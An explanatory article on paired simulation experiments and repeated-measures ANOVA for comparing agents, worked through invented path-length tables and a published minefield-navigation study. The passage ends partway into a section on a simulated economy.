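# Comparing autonomous agents in simulation with repeated-measures designs: paired runs, covariance structures and sphericity tests

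## What is a paired simulation experiment?

A paired simulation experiment runs several computer-controlled agents, or one agent under several settings, in the same simulated worlds and compares the results world by world. It is a type of repeated-measures design, which psychologists and medical researchers use to measure the same person under each of several treatments, so that each participant serves as their own control. In simulation, the world takes the place of the participant. Some worlds are hard for every agent and others are easy, so results from the same world tend to be correlated. Repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) uses this correlation to compare the agents more precisely.

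An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a route planner or a language model that operates software tools. An environment is one fully specified simulated world, such as an obstacle map. Machine-learning papers often use "environment" for a whole task with random starting positions, but in paired comparisons each starting position counts as a separate environment. A condition is whatever the experimenter varies within an environment, either the agent itself or a setting under which one agent runs. A run is one pass by one agent through one environment under one condition, and its outcome is the number recorded at the end, such as a path length or a score.

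The randomness in a simulator comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. A seed is the number that fixes the generator's starting state, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) therefore treat the seed as an index to one particular world.

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare three agents using 100 runs of each. An unpaired design draws a new environment for every run, 300 in all. A paired design draws 100 environments and runs all three agents in each one. Both designs take the same computing time and estimate the same quantity, the average difference between agents over all environments of that kind. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compares the two designs for two policies and shows that both estimates are unbiased,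 i.e., correct on average over many repetitions. The designs differ in how far the estimate from a single experiment is likely to be from the truth. In the simulation literature, the paired design is called the method of common random numbers.

Reusing a seed does not always reproduce the environment. A random number generator produces draws in order, so if one condition makes an extra draw, every later event receives a different number. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with a placebo vaccine. The placebo has no effect on infection, but the program makes one additional draw per vaccinated person, which changes the course of the epidemic from then on. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with two learning agents whose neural networks differ in size. Setting up the larger network takes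 more draws, so the two agents start in different places even though both runs use seed 0. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment fixes this case. Buffalo and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, which ties each draw to the identity of the event that uses it. Generating the maps beforehand and storing them also works if the environment is simple enough to store.

Paired runs don't have to share every source of randomness. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a language-model agent to work in a simulated back office where tools sometimes fail. In the paired version, all attempts at a task faced the same schedule of failures, while the agent's random choices stayed independent from one attempt to the next. This is the usual arrangement when the agent's behaviour is under study and randomness in the environment is a nuisance.

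### Variance, chance and the F ratio

An invented example can illustrate the statistical terms. Three route planners, A, B and C, each cross the same four obstacle maps, and the experimenter records the length of each path.

| Map | A | B | C | Map mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 123 | 129 | 125 |
| 2 | 127 | 139 | 139 | 135 |
| 3 | 135 | 145 | 155 | 145 |
| 4 | 151 | 153 | 161 | 155 |
| Agent mean | 134 | 140 | 146 | 140 |

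Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. For agent A, the distances from the mean of 134 are −11, −7, 1 and 17. Their squares add up to 460, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 153.3. Its square root, 12.4, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the path lengths. The divisor is 3 because distances from a mean always sum to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. The data therefore have three degrees of freedom, which is the number of values that can still vary after the mean has been estimated from the same data.

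Covariance measures whether two sets of numbers move together. For A and B, we multiply the two agents' distances from their own means on each map (−11 times −17 on map 1, and so on), add the products and again divide by 3. The result, 140, is positive because both agents had shorter paths than usual on maps 1 and 2 and longer ones on maps 3 and 4. Covariance depends on the units, so people usually divide it by the product of the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.89 here. If A and B had crossed different maps, any pairing of their runs would be arbitrary, and the expected correlation would be zero.

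The three planners' mean path lengths are 134, 140 and 146. With only four maps, these differences might be due to chance in which maps were drawn. The null hypothesis is that they are, i.e., that the planners have the same mean path length over all maps of this kind. Plain ANOVA, which treats all runs as independent, tests this hypothesis by comparing two measures of spread. The layout below follows the standard table in OpenStax's *The F Distribution and the F Ratio*, where k is the number of conditions and n is the total number of runs.

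| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents | 288 | k − 1 = 2 | 144.0 |
| Within agents | 1,588 | n − k = 9 | 176.4 |

The first sum of squares adds up the squared distances of the agent means from the overall mean of 140, counting each once for each of the four runs, which gives 4 × (36 + 0 + 36) = 288. The second adds up the squared distances of the runs from their own agent's mean, which gives 460 + 484 + 644 = 1588 for agents A, B and C. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and the F ratio is the first mean square divided by the second, 144.0 / 176.4 = 0.82. If the null hypothesis holds, both mean squares estimate the same underlying variance, so F should lie near 1. Real differences between agents increase only the numerator, so a large F is evidence against the null hypothesis.

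How large F must be depends on its two degrees of freedom, which the p-value takes into account. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model were correct, including the null hypothesis. With 2 and 9 degrees of freedom, an F of 0.82 gives p = 0.47. Researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when p is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, and this p-value is well above that. The result doesn't show that the planners are equally good, because a large p-value shows only that the data are unsurprising under the model, and they may be just as unsurprising under others. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so the size of the difference needs reporting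 as well.

An experiment may also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that the test comes out significant when a difference of a stated size exists. Power increases with more data and with less unexplained variation in the denominator of F, which pairing can reduce.

The p-value is calculated as if every assumption of the test were true, but the independence assumption is false here because the planners ran on the same four maps. Planner C took a longer path than A on all four, by 6, 12, 20 and 10 units, and B's path was never shorter than A's. The F of 0.82 doesn't reflect this pattern because plain ANOVA ignores which runs share a map. It leaves the large difference between easy and hard maps in the within-agent sum of squares, which it treats as noise. An F of 0.82 would be correct if the twelve runs had come from twelve different maps.

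### A navigating agent among obstacles

*Optimal Obstacle Placement with Disambiguations* (Aksakallı and Ceyhan, 2012) used the paired design on a large scale. In its simulation, an agent has to cross a square field, a 100 × 100 grid, from a point on the top edge to a point on the bottom edge. Some of the disks scattered over the field are true obstacles (mines, in the intended naval application), and the others are harmless clutter, such as rocks or debris. The agent knows where every disk is, but its sensor gives only a probability that a given disk is a true obstacle. To find out, the agent must go to the disk's edge and check, which adds 5 units to its path length. It may walk through a disk only after a check has shown the disk to be clutter. The outcome is the total path length, including the units added by checks.

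The same navigation algorithm steers the agent in all runs. It plans the shortest route after adding a penalty for every unchecked disk in the way, with larger penalties for disks that are more likely to be real obstacles. The agent follows this route until it reaches an unchecked disk, then checks the disk and plans again. This works well on average but occasionally works badly. In one illustrated field, the agent made 18 checks and ended with a path length of 311.8, although a detour around every disk would have had a length of 151.3. With the same clutter but a different arrangement of obstacles, it made one check and ended with a path length of 152.2.

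The authors take the side of whoever lays the obstacles and look for the arrangement that delays the agent most. Their conditions are therefore settings under which a single agent runs, and they varied three things:

- the type of clutter (6 types, from clustered to evenly spaced)
- the window within which the true obstacles lie (19 windows: the whole field, or a straight, V-shaped or W-shaped strip at various distances from the target)
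- the number of true obstacles (20, 30, 40, 50 or 60)

That makes 6 × 19 × 5 = 570 combinations. At 100 runs each, the experiment had 57,000 runs, or about 150 hours of computing at the reported average of 9.5 seconds per run.

Aksakallı and Ceyhan used 600 clutter maps, a hundred of each type, instead of the 57,000 they would have needed with a new map for every run. They used the first map of a given type for the first run of all 95 combinations of window and obstacle number, the second map for the second run, and so on. They also discarded every candidate map that did not have exactly 100 clutter disks, so that differences in the amount of clutter could not add to the variation in path length. They reused maps to increase precision, and a pilot study had supported this reasoning.

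Each map has only one clutter type, so runs are paired across windows and obstacle numbers but not across clutter types. A comparison between clutter types compares one hundred maps with a different hundred. Runs on the same map share only the clutter. The program places the true obstacles at random inside their window for each run, so repeating a run with the same map, window and number of obstacles would give a somewhat different path length. In this study, "environment" therefore means the clutter map, and the exact position of the obstacles is part of the noise.

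### Resetting the world

A well-known weakness of repeated measures on people is that the first task trains or tires participants before the second. The course notes *Repeated measures* distinguish carry-over effects, where one task influences the response to the next, from period effects such as fatigue, and recommend presenting the tasks in random order or counterbalancing them. Counterbalancing means listing all possible orders and assigning participants to them as evenly as possible. This is manageable with three conditions, which have six orders, but 95 conditions have more orders than any experiment could use.

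A simulator makes the precaution unnecessary, provided that it restarts from the same state. Aksakallı and Ceyhan point out that each obstacle pattern is removed from the clutter map before the next is added, so no trace of the earlier run remains. The map is in the same condition after 95 runs as after one, and the runs could take place in any order, or all at once on different machines, without changing any path length.

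The agent must also start each run afresh. The navigating agent of 2012 keeps nothing between runs, but many agents retain something. A reinforcement-learning agent, which improves by trial and error, may keep updating its network, and a language-model agent may keep notes in a file. If such an agent crosses map 1 under condition A and then under condition B, it starts the second run with what it learned about the map in the first, and that advantage is wrongly attributed to B. Changes to the environment can also carry over. In a simulated office like Sakib's, where the agent can cancel orders and issue refunds, an order cancelled in one run must be open again at the start of the next.

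The simplest way to prevent order effects is to restore a saved copy of both agent and world before every run. Experimenters can still study learning this way, as long as the learning happens within a run. Each of Sharma's runs, for instance, consists of a complete course of training followed by an evaluation, and the seed fixes the starting point of the whole course. Each policy is trained from scratch, and nothing carries over from one to the other. Order matters again only if the experimenter wants the agent to carry its experience from run to run. In that case, the experimenter can use the methods used with human participants (random order, counterbalancing, a term for order in the statistical model).

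### Counting environments

The 57,000 path lengths are not 57,000 independent pieces of evidence. The same problem arises in laboratory experiments. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could get ten numbers by weighing one male and one female brain five times each, or by weighing the brains of five males and five females once each. Only the second set tests the hypothesis, which is about the sexes and not about two particular mice. Treating the first set as if it were the second is pseudoreplication, which inflates the apparent sample size and therefore the rate of false positives. In a random sample of 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring, Lazic and colleagues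 found pseudoreplication in 46% and clearly correct replication in only 22%.

The conclusion of a simulation study is normally meant to hold for a kind of environment, such as clustered minefields. The environment is therefore the unit of replication, and the sample size is the number of environments. Sharma likewise treats the seed as the unit of randomisation. In the 2012 study, each clutter type has a sample size of 100, although it accounts for 9,500 runs. Repeating the runs on each map would be useful because it would average out the luck of where the obstacles fell, but it would not add a map. If planners A, B and C crossed their four maps a thousand times each, the experimenter would know very precisely how they compare on those maps, but the sample size would still be four.

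Aksakallı and Ceyhan's study includes the limiting case, a single environment. In addition to simulated clutter, they used a real minefield from a U.S. Navy data set, with 27 clutter disks and 12 mines. They kept the clutter in place, repositioned the 12 mines according to each of the 19 windows, and ran each window 100 times, for a total of 1,900 runs. Mean path lengths ranged from 112.1 to 114.6, compared with 111.46 for the mines in their original positions, and the differences between windows were significant (p < 0.0001). They analyzed these data with plain ANOVA instead of repeated-measures ANOVA because, they wrote, it was "as if the same subject receives all 1900 realizations of treatments".

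That choice is sound, but it narrows the scope of the result. When an experiment uses several maps, runs on the same map are correlated because the maps differ. Here the map never changes, so it cannot make some runs longer than others. Within a window, only the random placement of the mines varies, and it is drawn separately for each run, so the independence that plain ANOVA requires is reasonable if the map is treated as fixed. The p-value then applies to new random placements of 12 mines in the same windows with the same clutter. For such placements, there is strong evidence of a difference of about 2%, which the authors describe as "not drastic".

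This result does not extend to other minefields. Generalising would require knowing how much the advantage of one window over another changes from map to map, which cannot be estimated from one map. Another thousand runs on that map would shrink the p-value but would not supply this information. Evaluators of language models face the same distinction. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the U.S. standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because it includes the chance involved in which questions were selected, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

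The real minefield provides some check on the simulations, because this one map did not come from the process that generated the 600 simulated ones, and its clutter resembled none of the six simulated types. When Aksakallı and Ceyhan repeated the exercise on it with 20 to 60 mines, the broad pattern was similar. Straight strips near the target delayed the agent most when there were few mines, and V-shaped strips nearer the start delayed it most when there were many. Aksakallı and Ceyhan limit their conclusions to the setup they tested and expect the results to change with different clutter, different windows or a different penalty for checking a disk.

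## How does repeated-measures ANOVA separate agents from environments?

Repeated-measures ANOVA estimates how hard each environment is from the average score of all agents in it, and removes that part of the variation before comparing the agents. Plain ANOVA leaves it in the denominator of F. The method starts from a model of each score:

score = overall mean + condition effect + environment effect + residual

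The condition effect is the difference between one agent's mean and the overall mean, and the environment effect is the same difference for one map. The residual is whatever remains. The maps are a sample from a larger population, so the model treats their effects as random draws with mean zero. The condition effects are fixed because the experimenter picked those agents and is interested in them specifically.

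Subtracting B's score from A's on the same map cancels the overall mean and the environment effect, leaving the difference between the two condition effects plus the difference between the two residuals. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this cancellation to leaderboards of language models. When two models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), task difficulty shifts both absolute scores but can't change which model ranks higher.

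### Three sums of squares

With k conditions and n environments there are nk scores. The distance of any score from the overall mean splits into three parts:

- condition mean − overall mean
- environment mean − overall mean
- score − condition mean − environment mean + overall mean, which is the residual

Squaring this sum gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products cancel when we add them up over all runs, because the first part sums to zero over conditions, the second sums to zero over environments, and the residuals sum to zero within every condition and every environment. This works only if every condition ran in every environment. The total sum of squares then divides exactly:

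| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | n × sum of squared (condition mean − overall mean) | k − 1 |
| Environments | k × sum of squared (environment mean − overall mean) | n − 1 |
| Residual | sum of squared residuals | (n − 1)(k − 1) |

The residual has (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom because the last residual in each row and column follows from the others. F is the mean square for conditions divided by the residual mean square, and it has k − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom.

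### The running table

The following path lengths are made up to show how the separation works. They replace the earlier example and now vary far more between maps than between agents.

| Map | A | B | C | Map mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 109 | 104.33 |
| 2 | 120 | 126 | 127 | 124.33 |
| 3 | 140 | 143 | 150 | 144.33 |
| 4 | 160 | 167 | 170 | 165.67 |
| Agent mean | 130 | 135 | 139 | 134.67 |

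The agent means differ from the overall mean by −4.67, 0.33 and 4.33. The squares of these differences add up to 40.67, and multiplying by the number of maps, four, gives 162.67. The map means differ from the overall mean by −30.33, −10.33, 9.67 and 31.00. The squares of these differences add up to 2,081.33, and multiplying by the number of agents, three, gives 6,244.

For the residuals, take agent B on map 2. The model predicts 134.67 + 0.33 − 10.33 = 124.67, the observed length is 126, and the residual is 1.33. The complete set is:

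| Map | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Their squares add up to 12.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 162.67 | 2 | 81.33 |
| Maps | 6,244.00 | 3 | 2,081.33 |
| Residual | 12.00 | 6 | 2.00 |

Repeated-measures ANOVA gives F(2, 6) = 81.33 / 2.00 = 40.7, with p about 0.0003. Plain ANOVA has the same numerator, but its denominator combines the last two rows into a sum of squares of 6,256 with 9 degrees of freedom, which is a mean square of 695.1. It gives F(2, 9) = 0.12 and p = 0.89. The map differences, which have nothing to do with which agent is better, make up 97% of all the variation in the table.

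In the earlier example, differences between maps account for 1,500 of the 1,588 units of variation that plain ANOVA treats as noise. Removing these differences from the error term raises F from 0.82 to 9.8 and lowers p from 0.47 to 0.013. The effect is smaller when maps differ less.

We could also subtract each map's mean from its three scores and analyze what is left. *Repeated-Measures Designs*, a textbook chapter, notes that this is algebraically equivalent. But software given only the adjusted scores won't account for the four map means already estimated from the data. It would divide the residual sum of squares by 9 instead of 6 and report an F of 61.

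Pairing uses up degrees of freedom, but removing the differences between subjects from the error term can far outweigh that loss. The chapter's example, also fictitious, follows nine migraine patients through five weeks, two before relaxation training and three during it. The repeated-measures F for weeks is 85.04, with 32 degrees of freedom in the denominator. If the same numbers had come from 45 different people, the denominator would have 40 degrees of freedom, but F would be only 34.15 because the differences between people would count as noise.

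Some agent evaluations still use plain ANOVA on shared tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared language models on 19 tasks this way and acknowledges that a statistical model with task effects would have been more appropriate. It calls the plain analysis conservative, meaning less likely than it should be to find a difference. That is normally true when each task supplies one score per model. It can be false when the analysis treats repeated runs as separate tasks, because the F-test's denominator then has far too many degrees of freedom and may leave out most of the variation in how models compare from task to task.

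### What the residual contains

The model so far assumes that a hard map adds the same amount to every agent's path. But an agent that tends to take detours may do well on maps with open edges and badly elsewhere. Statisticians call this an interaction between condition and environment. With only one run per agent and map, the interaction cannot be separated from chance variation within the run, because both end up in the residual.

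The F test is still valid when there is an interaction. *Repeated-Measures Designs* gives the expected mean squares for a model that includes one. The residual mean square estimates the variance from luck plus the variance from the interaction. The mean square for conditions, which here are the agents, estimates the same sum plus a term that is zero when all conditions have the same true mean. If the agents don't really differ, the ratio of the two mean squares should therefore still be near 1. The corresponding test for environments is less straightforward, but it would show only that some maps are harder than others, which the experimenter usually knows already.

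Repeated runs in each cell separate the interaction between agent and environment from random noise. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, ran several trials of each scenario and divided the variation in scores into four components: scenario, model, the interaction of model and scenario, and trial-to-trial noise. A large interaction means that the ranking of models depends on which scenarios the benchmark includes.

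To generalize to new environments, the denominator of the F-ratio must include the agent-by-environment interaction. Dividing by the trial noise alone, which is smaller, tests only whether the agents differ on these particular environments. An easy way to include the interaction is to average all repeats in a cell first and analyze one number per agent and environment. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) did this with simulated agents that all faced the same 40 blocks of environments. It reduced all measurements within a block to a single value before testing, so the sample size was 40.

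### Two conditions: the paired t-test

With two conditions, repeated-measures ANOVA is equivalent to the paired t-test of whether the average difference within pairs is zero. For agents A and B alone, B's path is longer than A's by 4, 6, 3 and 7 units on the four maps, an average of 5. These differences have a variance of 10/3 = 3.33, so the standard error of their mean is the square root of 3.33/4, or 0.913. The t statistic is 5 / 0.913 = 5.48 with 3 degrees of freedom.

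For the ANOVA, each agent's mean is 2.5 units from their common mean, so the sum of squares for agents is 4 × (6.25 + 6.25) = 50. The residual sum of squares is 5, half the sum of the differences' squared deviations from their mean. Dividing it by 3 degrees of freedom gives 1.67, so F is 50 / 1.67 = 30, which is 5.48 squared. Both tests give p = 0.012.

Both are also special cases of a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed effects for conditions with random effects for environments. *A little-known fact* (2018) points out that the paired t-test is equivalent to a mixed model in which each subject has its own baseline. The course chapter *Repeated Measures ANOVA* shows the same for three conditions, using invented body weights for six people, each measured three times. Plain ANOVA gives F = 1.50 (p = 0.25). Subtracting the differences between people by hand gives F = 12.53 (p = 0.002),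 and a mixed model with a random baseline for each person gives the same result. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) used such a model to compare memory policies for simulated agents, with random baselines for both the scenario and the seed.

### Factors that vary between environments

Aksakallı and Ceyhan's study has a mixed, or split-plot, design because the number of obstacles varied within maps and clutter type varied between them. The term "split-plot" comes from agriculture, where a farmer might irrigate whole plots differently and sow several varieties within each plot. *A framework for classifying and visualising experimental designs* (2026) describes each subject in such a design as nested in one level of the between factor and crossed with the within factor, since it is measured at every level of the latter.

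The two factors need different denominators. Suppose that maps 1 and 2 in the running table have clustered clutter and maps 3 and 4 have evenly spaced clutter. The mean path is 114.33 on the clustered maps and 155.00 on the others. This difference includes whatever made those four maps individually easy or hard, and only two maps of each type are available to average it out. The agents' means don't have this problem because all three agents crossed the same four maps. The analysis therefore splits both the map row and the residual row of the earlier table:

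| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter type | 4,961.33 | 1 | 4,961.33 | 7.74 |
| Maps of the same type | 1,282.67 | 2 | 641.33 | |
| Agents | 162.67 | 2 | 81.33 | 34.9 |
| Agents × clutter type | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Residual | 9.33 | 4 | 2.33 | |

The F for clutter type is 4,961.33 / 641.33 = 7.74, with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.11. A difference of 40 units is therefore not significant with two maps per type, which is reasonable because maps of the same type differ by 20 units or more. Dividing by the residual instead would give an F of 2,126 and a p-value of about one in a million. *AgroDesign* (2026), a paper on software for agricultural experiments, calls confusing error terms in this way a common source of incorrect inference.

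The agents' F of 34.9 is slightly lower than the earlier 40.7 because estimating the interaction took two degrees of freedom from the residual. In general, with g groups and N environments in total, the between factor has g − 1 and N − g degrees of freedom. The within factor has k − 1, the interaction has (g − 1)(k − 1), and their shared residual has (N − g)(k − 1). At any one window, the 2012 study's 600 maps, six clutter types and five obstacle numbers give 5 and 594 degrees of freedom for clutter, 4 for obstacle number, 20 for the interaction and 2,376 for the residual.

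### What an interaction means

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the table above, C's path is 8 units longer than A's on clustered maps and 10 units longer on evenly spaced ones. The interaction is the difference between these differences, 2 units, which could easily be due to chance (F = 0.57). *MedicalHarness* (2026), a practical example, compares language models and harnesses, the software around a model. Its interaction term is what remains of a pair's mean score after subtracting the overall mean, the effect of the model and the effect of the harness. This term measures whether a harness suits some models better than others.

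When both factors vary within environments, every term in the difference of differences can come from the same seeds. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) ran eight controllers through 192 combinations of task settings with the same 256 seeds for each, for a total of 393,216 episodes. To test whether the effect of one setting, width, depended on what the agent could observe, the paper took the change in success rate from width 1 to width 8 when the agent saw a history and subtracted the corresponding change when it saw only a snapshot. It estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds, not single episodes.

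In the minefields, the shape of the obstacle window and the number of obstacles interacted strongly (p < 0.0001). Averaged over clutter types, the most effective layout changed from straight to V-shaped strips between 30 and 40 obstacles. An overall ranking of the shapes would therefore mislead someone who has only 20 mines to lay. Aksakallı and Ceyhan believe the agent goes around the edge of dense obstacle fields to avoid checking disks.

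Clutter type and obstacle number also interacted significantly overall (p < 0.0001), but not when the obstacles could lie anywhere in the field (p = 0.57). Aksakallı and Ceyhan compared the overall means of two factors only if their interaction was not significant, which is safe but stricter than necessary. Although the size of the gap varied, paths at every obstacle number were longest on average in the most regular type of clutter and shortest in the two clustered types. It is therefore still informative to say that regular clutter delays the agent more than clustered clutter does. A plot of the means shows whether the lines cross or only spread apart, which cannot be determined from the p-value alone.

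### Assumptions

The p-values depend on four assumptions:

- the environments are independent of one another
- the residuals are roughly normal, i.e., they follow a bell-shaped curve
- the variances and covariances of the conditions are the same in every group of environments, if there are groups
- sphericity holds, i.e., all pairwise differences between conditions have the same variance

Independence between environments matters most, because the method cannot correct for dependence between them. Entering each map of the running table twice doubles all sums of squares, raises the residual degrees of freedom from 6 to 14, and increases F from 40.7 to 94.9 without adding any information. Real cases are less obvious. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) matched runs by simulator seed, but in one stage the agents' first prompt within a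 condition was identical in every block. The paper concluded that these blocks measured repeated answers to one fixed input, not replication across distinct environments. Runs within an environment need not be independent, because the environment effect accounts for what they share.

Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated*, tested the other three assumptions by simulation. They generated data with no real effects for two groups and three repeated measures, under 5,250 combinations of settings, and counted how often tests at the 5% level were significant. Non-normality alone had little effect on this false-positive rate. With equal group sizes, the rate for the comparison between groups stayed between 3.6% and 7.3%, even when the data were strongly skewed and one group's variances were five times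 the other's.

Unequal group sizes made unequal variances much more serious. When the smaller group had the larger variances, the error rate reached 19.7% for the between factor and 27.3% for the within factor in the worst combinations. When the larger group had the larger variances, the rate for the between factor fell as low as 0.4%, so the test would miss many real differences. Blanca and colleagues advise planning groups of similar size, which is easy in a simulator. Aksakallı and Ceyhan used equal groups and report that their residuals looked roughly normal, so neither assumption is a serious worry in their study.

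The sphericity assumption applies only to the within factor and its interactions. With equal groups, strong violations raised the error rate of the ordinary F test to as much as 13.9% for the within factor and 11.8% for the interaction. An experiment with two conditions cannot violate sphericity because there is only one difference between conditions. With three or more conditions and equal groups of independent environments, sphericity is the assumption most likely to distort the result.

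## How much power does pairing add, and when does it add none?

The gain from pairing depends on the within-environment correlation ρ, the correlation between two conditions' scores across environments. When ρ is close to 1, a few dozen shared environments can give as much precision as thousands of separate ones. When ρ is near zero, pairing changes almost nothing, and when ρ is negative, it makes the comparison less precise.

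### The variance of a difference

Take two agents whose scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across environments. On any one map, call their distances from their own means a and b. The difference between the agents then lies a − b away from its average, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaged over all maps, a² and b² become the two variances and ab becomes the covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₂. Taking the mean over n independent maps divides the result by n:

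variance of the mean paired difference = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

If each agent had its own n maps, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be (σ₁² + σ₂²) / n. Both designs use 2n runs.

In the report's first example, planners A and B had variances of 153.3 and 161.3 and a covariance of 140. The variance of their difference is 153.3 + 161.3 − 2(140) ≈ 34.7 on shared maps and 314.7 on separate ones, which is 9.1 times as large. Running both planners on the same four maps therefore estimates their difference about as precisely as running each planner on its own set of 36 maps.

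When the two variances are equal, the formulas reduce to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for paired runs and 2σ²/n for independent runs. Each paired run then gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ) independent runs, which Sharma expresses as an effective sample size. The table below applies these formulas to two agents compared in 50 environments, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 and whose true means differ by 5. The power figures use Sharma's approximation, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 minus the true difference divided by its standard error.

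| ρ | Independent runs per paired run | Standard error relative to unpaired | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.77 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.32 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | over 99% |

A correlation of 0.4 saves only 40% of the runs. Most of the gain comes at high correlations, where going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the required runs by another factor of ten.

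Unequal variances limit the gain from pairing. The ratio of the difference's variance without pairing to its variance with pairing is (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂). If one agent's standard deviation is three times the other's, the ratio is only 2.5 even with a perfect correlation. Hard maps slow the more variable agent much more than the steady one, so the difference between them still depends on which maps the experimenter drew.

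Pairing also does not improve the precision of each agent's own mean, so separate error bars for two agents can overlap heavily even when the difference between them is clear. The error bar for the difference is the relevant one for comparing the agents.

### More than two conditions

The same factor appears in the F test if the scores have compound symmetry, i.e., one variance σ² for all conditions and one covariance ρσ² for all pairs. The environment effect then has variance ρσ², which leaves σ²(1 − ρ) for the residual. The power of the test depends on its degrees of freedom and on the noncentrality parameter λ, which measures how large the true differences are compared with the residual variance:

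λ = nΣα² / (σ²(1 − ρ))

Here α is the distance of a condition's true mean from the overall mean, and the sum runs over the k conditions. In an unpaired design, the denominator is σ². With enough data, F averages about 1 + λ/(k − 1). For three agents with effects of −4, 0 and 4, a standard deviation of 20 and 50 environments, λ is 4 without pairing and 20 with pairing at a correlation of 0.8. Pairing therefore raises the average F from about 3 to about 11.

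With n environments, pairing removes n − 1 degrees of freedom for error, which is half of them when there are two conditions. Fewer degrees of freedom raise the value that the test statistic must exceed, and a very small correlation may not make up for this. For two conditions, the paired and unpaired designs require the same difference for significance when the correlation is about 0.31 with 5 environments, 0.06 with 20, and 0.01 with 100. An experimenter with only a few environments should therefore have some reason to expect a correlation before relying on pairing.

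### The 2012 pilot

Aksakallı and Ceyhan tried both designs before their main minefield study. They scattered the clutter uniformly at random and placed 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 obstacles in the same area, with 100 repetitions of each number. In the first setup, they used each clutter map for all five obstacle numbers, which took 100 maps. In the second, they used a new map for every run, which took 500. The F statistic for the effect of obstacle number was 45.91 with shared maps and 27.75 with new ones.

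The conditions and the number of runs were the same, so under compound symmetry the two noncentrality parameters differ only by the factor 1/(1 − ρ). The ratio of the F values is 1.65, which implies a correlation of 1 − 27.75/45.91, or about 0.4. The estimate is still 0.4 if 1 is first subtracted from each F, because F averages about 1 when there is no effect. Testing every obstacle number on the same 100 maps therefore gave about as much power as testing each one on 165 fresh maps. If the same ratio held throughout the main study, getting the same power from fresh maps would have taken about 250 hours of computing instead of 150.

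A moderate correlation is to be expected here, because the runs shared their clutter but not their obstacle positions, which strongly affect the path. The correlation would probably have been higher if the 30-obstacle run had reused the first 20 obstacle positions, the 40-obstacle run the first 30, and so on.

However, both F values could change a lot if the whole pilot were repeated. If the true effects were as large as the estimates, F would have a standard deviation of roughly 7.5 for shared maps and 5.5 for fresh ones. The observed ratio of 1.65 is then compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, which corresponds to correlations from zero to about 0.6. Aksakallı and Ceyhan report a similar trend for other types of clutter and obstacle layout, which makes a correlation of zero less plausible, but they don't give the figures.

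The paper gives 4 and 495 degrees of freedom for both tests. That is right for the fresh maps (500 runs minus 5 means), but the classical repeated-measures test has 4 and 99 × 4 = 396. The difference hardly affects the p-value, because the 5% threshold for F is about 2.39 with either number and both results are far above it. The 495 probably comes from software that fits a covariance structure as a regression and reports runs minus means whatever the correlation, in which case F is unaffected. If the residual sum of squares had instead been divided by 495, the correct F would be 36.7 and the implied correlation about 0.24.

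Sharing maps also makes the comparison between clutter types less precise. If runs on the same map have a positive correlation ρ, the average of k runs on one map has 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance of the average of k runs on different maps. With 95 conditions per map and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, that factor is 38.6. The 9,500 runs for one clutter type would then estimate its mean path length about as well as 246 runs on separate maps. This was a sensible trade for this study, because whoever lays the mines can choose their number and position but not the clutter.

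### A simulated economy with 22 seeds

Sharma found much higher correlations in a learned economic simulator, where a government sets taxes and 100 households decide how much to work and save, all learning by trial and error. The experiment compared a government that could only tax and spend with one that could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both from the same 22 seeds, giving 44 runs, and repeated the experiment for three government objectives: raising GDP, reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two.

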